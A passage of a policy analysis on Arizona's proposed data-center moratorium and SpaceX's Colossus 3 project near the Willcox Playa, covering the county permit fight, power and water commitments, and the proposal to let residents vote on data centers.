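On 12 November Mayes and representatives of Hobbs and Priya Sundareshan, who will be Senate president, said the legislature would take up a moratorium in January, Boan reported. Their comments showed much less agreement about whether to pass one.

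Mayes took the most definite position, calling for no new data centers until the state knew whether it had enough electricity to serve them. She called the Ahwatukee project and the SpaceX proposal "literally madness." Sundareshan, who had already backed several bills to regulate the industry, said Mayes's moratorium "may well be one way to go" while lawmakers worked out requirements for water and energy use. She cited the late rush for tax exemptions as a reason to act quickly. By Mayes's count, the Commerce Authority had approved 107 applications before the tax-break pause began.

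Hobbs's spokesman, Christian Slater, did not endorse a moratorium. He said she would try to make the tax-break pause permanent and create "guardrails" on energy costs and water pumping, while listening to communities worried about data centers. She had held essentially the same position in September, but after the election she no longer had to negotiate it with a Republican legislature.

Mayes and Hobbs disagree mostly about what should come first. Mayes wants to stop approvals until the state has a plan, while Hobbs would go straight to writing rules and let projects continue in the meantime. Democrats have little need for a long pause if they can agree on the rules in one session. Otherwise, Mayes's version could halt approvals for years, and Hobbs's could let the most important projects get approved under the old rules. A compromise might combine rules on power and water with a short pause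 that ends on a fixed date, and require agencies to put the rules into effect before then.

John Kavanagh, who will lead the Senate's Republican minority, called the effort too late. He said the tax-break pause, which he had defended in June, was so poorly worded that more than 100 data centers were already in the pipeline and "they can't stop" them. But a tax certificate only exempts a company from sales tax and doesn't give it permission to build. Certified projects that still need a rezoning, a permit or a power agreement could be subject to a moratorium, depending on how lawmakers write it. Kavanagh also objected that the country needs data centers for defense and computing, which applies more to a permanent ban than to a short pause.

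Timing is a harder problem for the bill's supporters. Arizona laws normally take effect about 90 days after the legislative session ends. If the 2027 session lasted into June, as the last one did, the moratorium would not begin until September. An emergency clause would make the bill effective immediately, but it requires a two-thirds vote in each chamber, which Democrats are unlikely to reach without Republican votes. Without the clause, developers could have most of a year to seek approvals before the moratorium began, and June's rush for tax exemptions suggests that many would.

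Mayes also has powers that don't depend on the legislature. She told Boan she would be "very aggressive" in using antitrust law, and in using nuisance law against industrial-scale water users that harm their neighbors. Her model is a settlement in January with Riverview, a dairy that pumps groundwater near Willcox, in Cochise County. De Leon reports that the $11 million deal pays to replace neighbors' dried-up wells, and that Riverview will stop irrigating 2,000 acres within 12 years. Nuisance law is suited to data centers that pump a lot of groundwater or make a lot of noise. But it usually helps neighbors only once the harm has started or is close, so it is a poor substitute for rules set in advance.

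### SpaceX's plan for Colossus 3

The first data center Mayes has tried to slow since the election is proposed for Cochise County, in the southeastern corner of the state. Tombstone Resources, a SpaceX subsidiary, applied on 30 October to build it near the Willcox Playa, a dry lakebed where tens of thousands of sandhill cranes spend the winter. Elon Musk later named the project Colossus 3. SpaceX puts the investment at more than $50 billion. The data center would be the largest in Arizona and one of the largest in the United States, according to *SpaceX proposes massive data center in southern Arizona* (Migoya, 2026).

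In March the county's planning staff proposed requiring a special use authorization for every data center. *Docket R-26-01 (Data Centers)* (McLachlan, 2026) gives the rapid growth of large projects as the reason. The supervisors adopted data center rules that spring, so SpaceX needs a permit from the county's Planning and Zoning Commission, a volunteer board due to vote on 9 December. The commission's decision is final unless someone appeals to the Board of Supervisors.

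County staff recommended approval with 13 conditions, according to Tucson Daily Brief's *County planners recommend approving SpaceX's Cochise data center, with 13 conditions* (2026). Approval on those terms would let SpaceX build around the clock and put up computer buildings up to 40 feet tall and cooling equipment up to 80 feet tall, above the usual 30-foot limit. Staff wrote that the dust and noise of a project this size could not be fully mitigated.

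The permit would initially cover 747 of the about 1,351 acres that SpaceX owns or is buying. County staff could add land later without another commission vote, as long as the change did not make things noticeably worse for neighbors. That leaves a lot to the staff's judgment, since the extra land would be almost as large as the original site.

### Mayes's letter and the replies

On 19 November Mayes asked the commission to postpone its vote until state and federal agencies had finished reviewing the project. If the commission went ahead anyway, she wanted the permit to have no effect, and the county to issue no building permits, until the project had received every other approval.

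SpaceX replied five days later that a delay would only push the other approvals back. The Corporation Commission must approve the company's power agreement, and state and county agencies must issue permits for grading, road access, dust and buildings. Tucson Daily Brief's *SpaceX asks Cochise County to keep its Dec. 9 data center hearing* (2026) lists several conditions the company offered to accept instead of a delay. SpaceX would pay for an independent traffic review and an emergency plan, and consult Fort Huachuca, an Army post that tests electronics in the area.

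On 1 December the Cochise County supervisors voted three to zero to tell Mayes that her letter deserved "no more consideration than any other letter from a private citizen" living outside the county. They wrote that state law gives counties power over land use and that she had cited no legal authority, according to Tucson Daily Brief's *Cochise supervisors vote 3-0 to tell Mayes her SpaceX data center letter* (2026). They also asked whether she wanted the delay so that a statewide pause could take effect first.

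The supervisors and Mayes had been fighting since July over her role in another industrial project, and the county was preparing to sue her office for records, so neither was inclined to trust the other. But the question about the pause was fair, because the legislature could not pass one before January, and a long enough delay would leave SpaceX without its county permit when lawmakers began work.

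The supervisors are right that a county permit would not let SpaceX switch on the data center, but they understate its value to the company. If SpaceX obtained the permit in December and began spending heavily, it might already have a vested right to finish the project when an ordinary moratorium took effect.

Mayes's fallback request dealt with this better than her request for a delay. Under it, the commission could have held its hearing on time and decided the land question, while SpaceX waited for the other approvals before building. The staff's conditions don't require that wait. They tie each stage's power hookup to confirmation from the local electric cooperatives, so the company could put up buildings before it had power for them.

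The supervisors also pointed out that Mayes had lost Cochise County by more than ten percentage points. That result is weak evidence of how voters viewed Colossus 3, because SpaceX's subsidiary applied only four days before the election and most voters had probably not heard of the project.

### SpaceX's answers on power and water

Mayes says the data center would need close to 20 percent of Arizona's current generating capacity (Davis, 2026, *Mayes says SpaceX data center could put Arizona's energy supply at risk*). The power would not all have to come from Arizona, because SpaceX plans to buy it wholesale from across the western grid through two member-owned utilities, the Arizona Electric Power Cooperative and the Sulphur Springs Valley Electric Cooperative. A utility executive expects most of it to be solar and wind power (Davis, *SpaceX data center near Willcox eyes solar, wind power,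 utility executive says*). The project would eventually need new transmission lines, which may have to run through other parts of the state.

SpaceX told De Leon on 3 December that there would be "no gas turbines and no on-site power plant". Each of up to nine buildings would have about 10 megawatts of natural-gas generators for outages and testing. Mayes doubts such promises because of Colossus 1, a data center that one of Musk's companies runs in Memphis. She said the company promised to use power from the local utility, then installed refurbished jet engines because it didn't want to wait.

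The proposed terms would give households good protection against higher bills if they remain in the final agreement. SpaceX would prepay about $3.6 billion for grid upgrades, pay for its own electricity and post financial security before it received power. SpaceX has advertised that residential rates at the Sulphur Springs cooperative could fall by up to 40 percent. Its application gives a range of 10 to 40 percent, and the cooperative says the benefits depend on unfinished agreements and "are not guaranteed".

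Water is a smaller problem than the project's size suggests. SpaceX plans to use air cooling and estimates that the project would need 7 to 10 acre-feet a year, about as much as 20 to 30 homes, mostly for drinking water and restrooms. Filling the sealed cooling system would take a one-time supply of roughly 9 to 18 acre-feet (3 million to 6 million gallons). The company would prefer to use recycled wastewater from the power plant next door. These figures exclude water for construction and for generating the electricity.

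SpaceX says it supports making its water promises "enforceable conditions" for as long as the data center runs. The staff's conditions would make much of this binding by barring the use of groundwater for cooling and any new wells to serve the data center anywhere in the Willcox basin. If the commission adopts those conditions, Mayes's complaint that none of the company's promises is binding would no longer be true for groundwater. Her complaint is stronger on local benefits and the cost of roads and emergency services, which SpaceX and the county would settle in a separate contract after the commission votes.

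The public has had little chance to comment on the latest plan. The county stopped taking comments for the commission on 27 November, and SpaceX filed an updated application three days later, according to Tucson Daily Brief's *Mayes asks SpaceX to seek a delay in Cochise County's vote* (2026). On 8 December Mayes sent the company 42 questions and asked it to request a delay in the county's vote. She wanted written promises that it would never pump groundwater for the data center, build a gas plant anywhere in Arizona or run the site on temporary turbines. She also asked about the water spray proposed in the application as a backup for the hottest hours of the year, including how much water it could use.

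### The promised bill and votes by residents

On 3 December Mayes held her town hall in the gym of Cochise Elementary School. More than 40 people spoke, and most opposed the project. They worried about wells, wildlife, traffic and whether local people would get the jobs. *Residents seek binding pledges on SpaceX data center near Willcox* (Davis, 2026) reports that residents wanted SpaceX to make binding commitments on water, power and jobs.

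Mayes told them that "a moratorium proposal is going to be proposed in this session". She said her office would help draft it, she would support it, and she hoped Hobbs would sign it. She named no sponsor and gave no terms, so the gaps in her August call remain, including the size threshold and the treatment of half-approved projects. Colossus 3 makes the bill harder to draft, because exempting projects with local permits might exempt the one she went to Cochise County to talk about.

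Some people at the meeting supported the data center. A Willcox man said it would be hypocritical to oppose it when he uses his phone every day, and asked why the dairy had not caused the same outcry. Mayes replied that her office had stepped in over the dairy too. A woman said she trusted the supervisors and the electric cooperatives. Another man argued that the decision belonged to the county, and Mayes conceded that the county decides first.

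The supporters' main argument is jobs. SpaceX expects about 5,500 construction workers at the peak and about 1,000 permanent workers, including contractors. Even half that many permanent jobs would be far more than most Arizona data centers provide, and they would matter a lot in a rural county. The area's three state legislators, all Republicans, asked the commission to approve the project without waiting for other agencies. The City of Willcox did not oppose it, but wanted SpaceX to offset twice the water it uses by paying nearby farmers to pump less.

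Mayes also said her office would publish principles for handling data centers, including that residents should vote on proposals. Such votes would need a new state law, because the existing referendum right probably does not cover a planning commission's permit.

A vote would show whether the county's voters support the project, which the comment process cannot. Staff counted more than 1,000 comments and called the response "overwhelmingly opposed", but SpaceX mailed postcards about the project to nearly 51,000 addresses in the county. People who object are more likely to write, and nobody knows what those who didn't comment think. The promise of 1,000 jobs might well win over voters in a county that preferred Petersen to Mayes.

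Lawmakers would have to decide who could vote. A countywide vote would let people in Sierra Vista, more than an hour's drive away, outvote those living next to the site. If only near neighbors voted, a few hundred people could reject jobs for the whole county. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether a yes vote could override the statewide pause. If it couldn't, the vote would have no effect until the pause ended.
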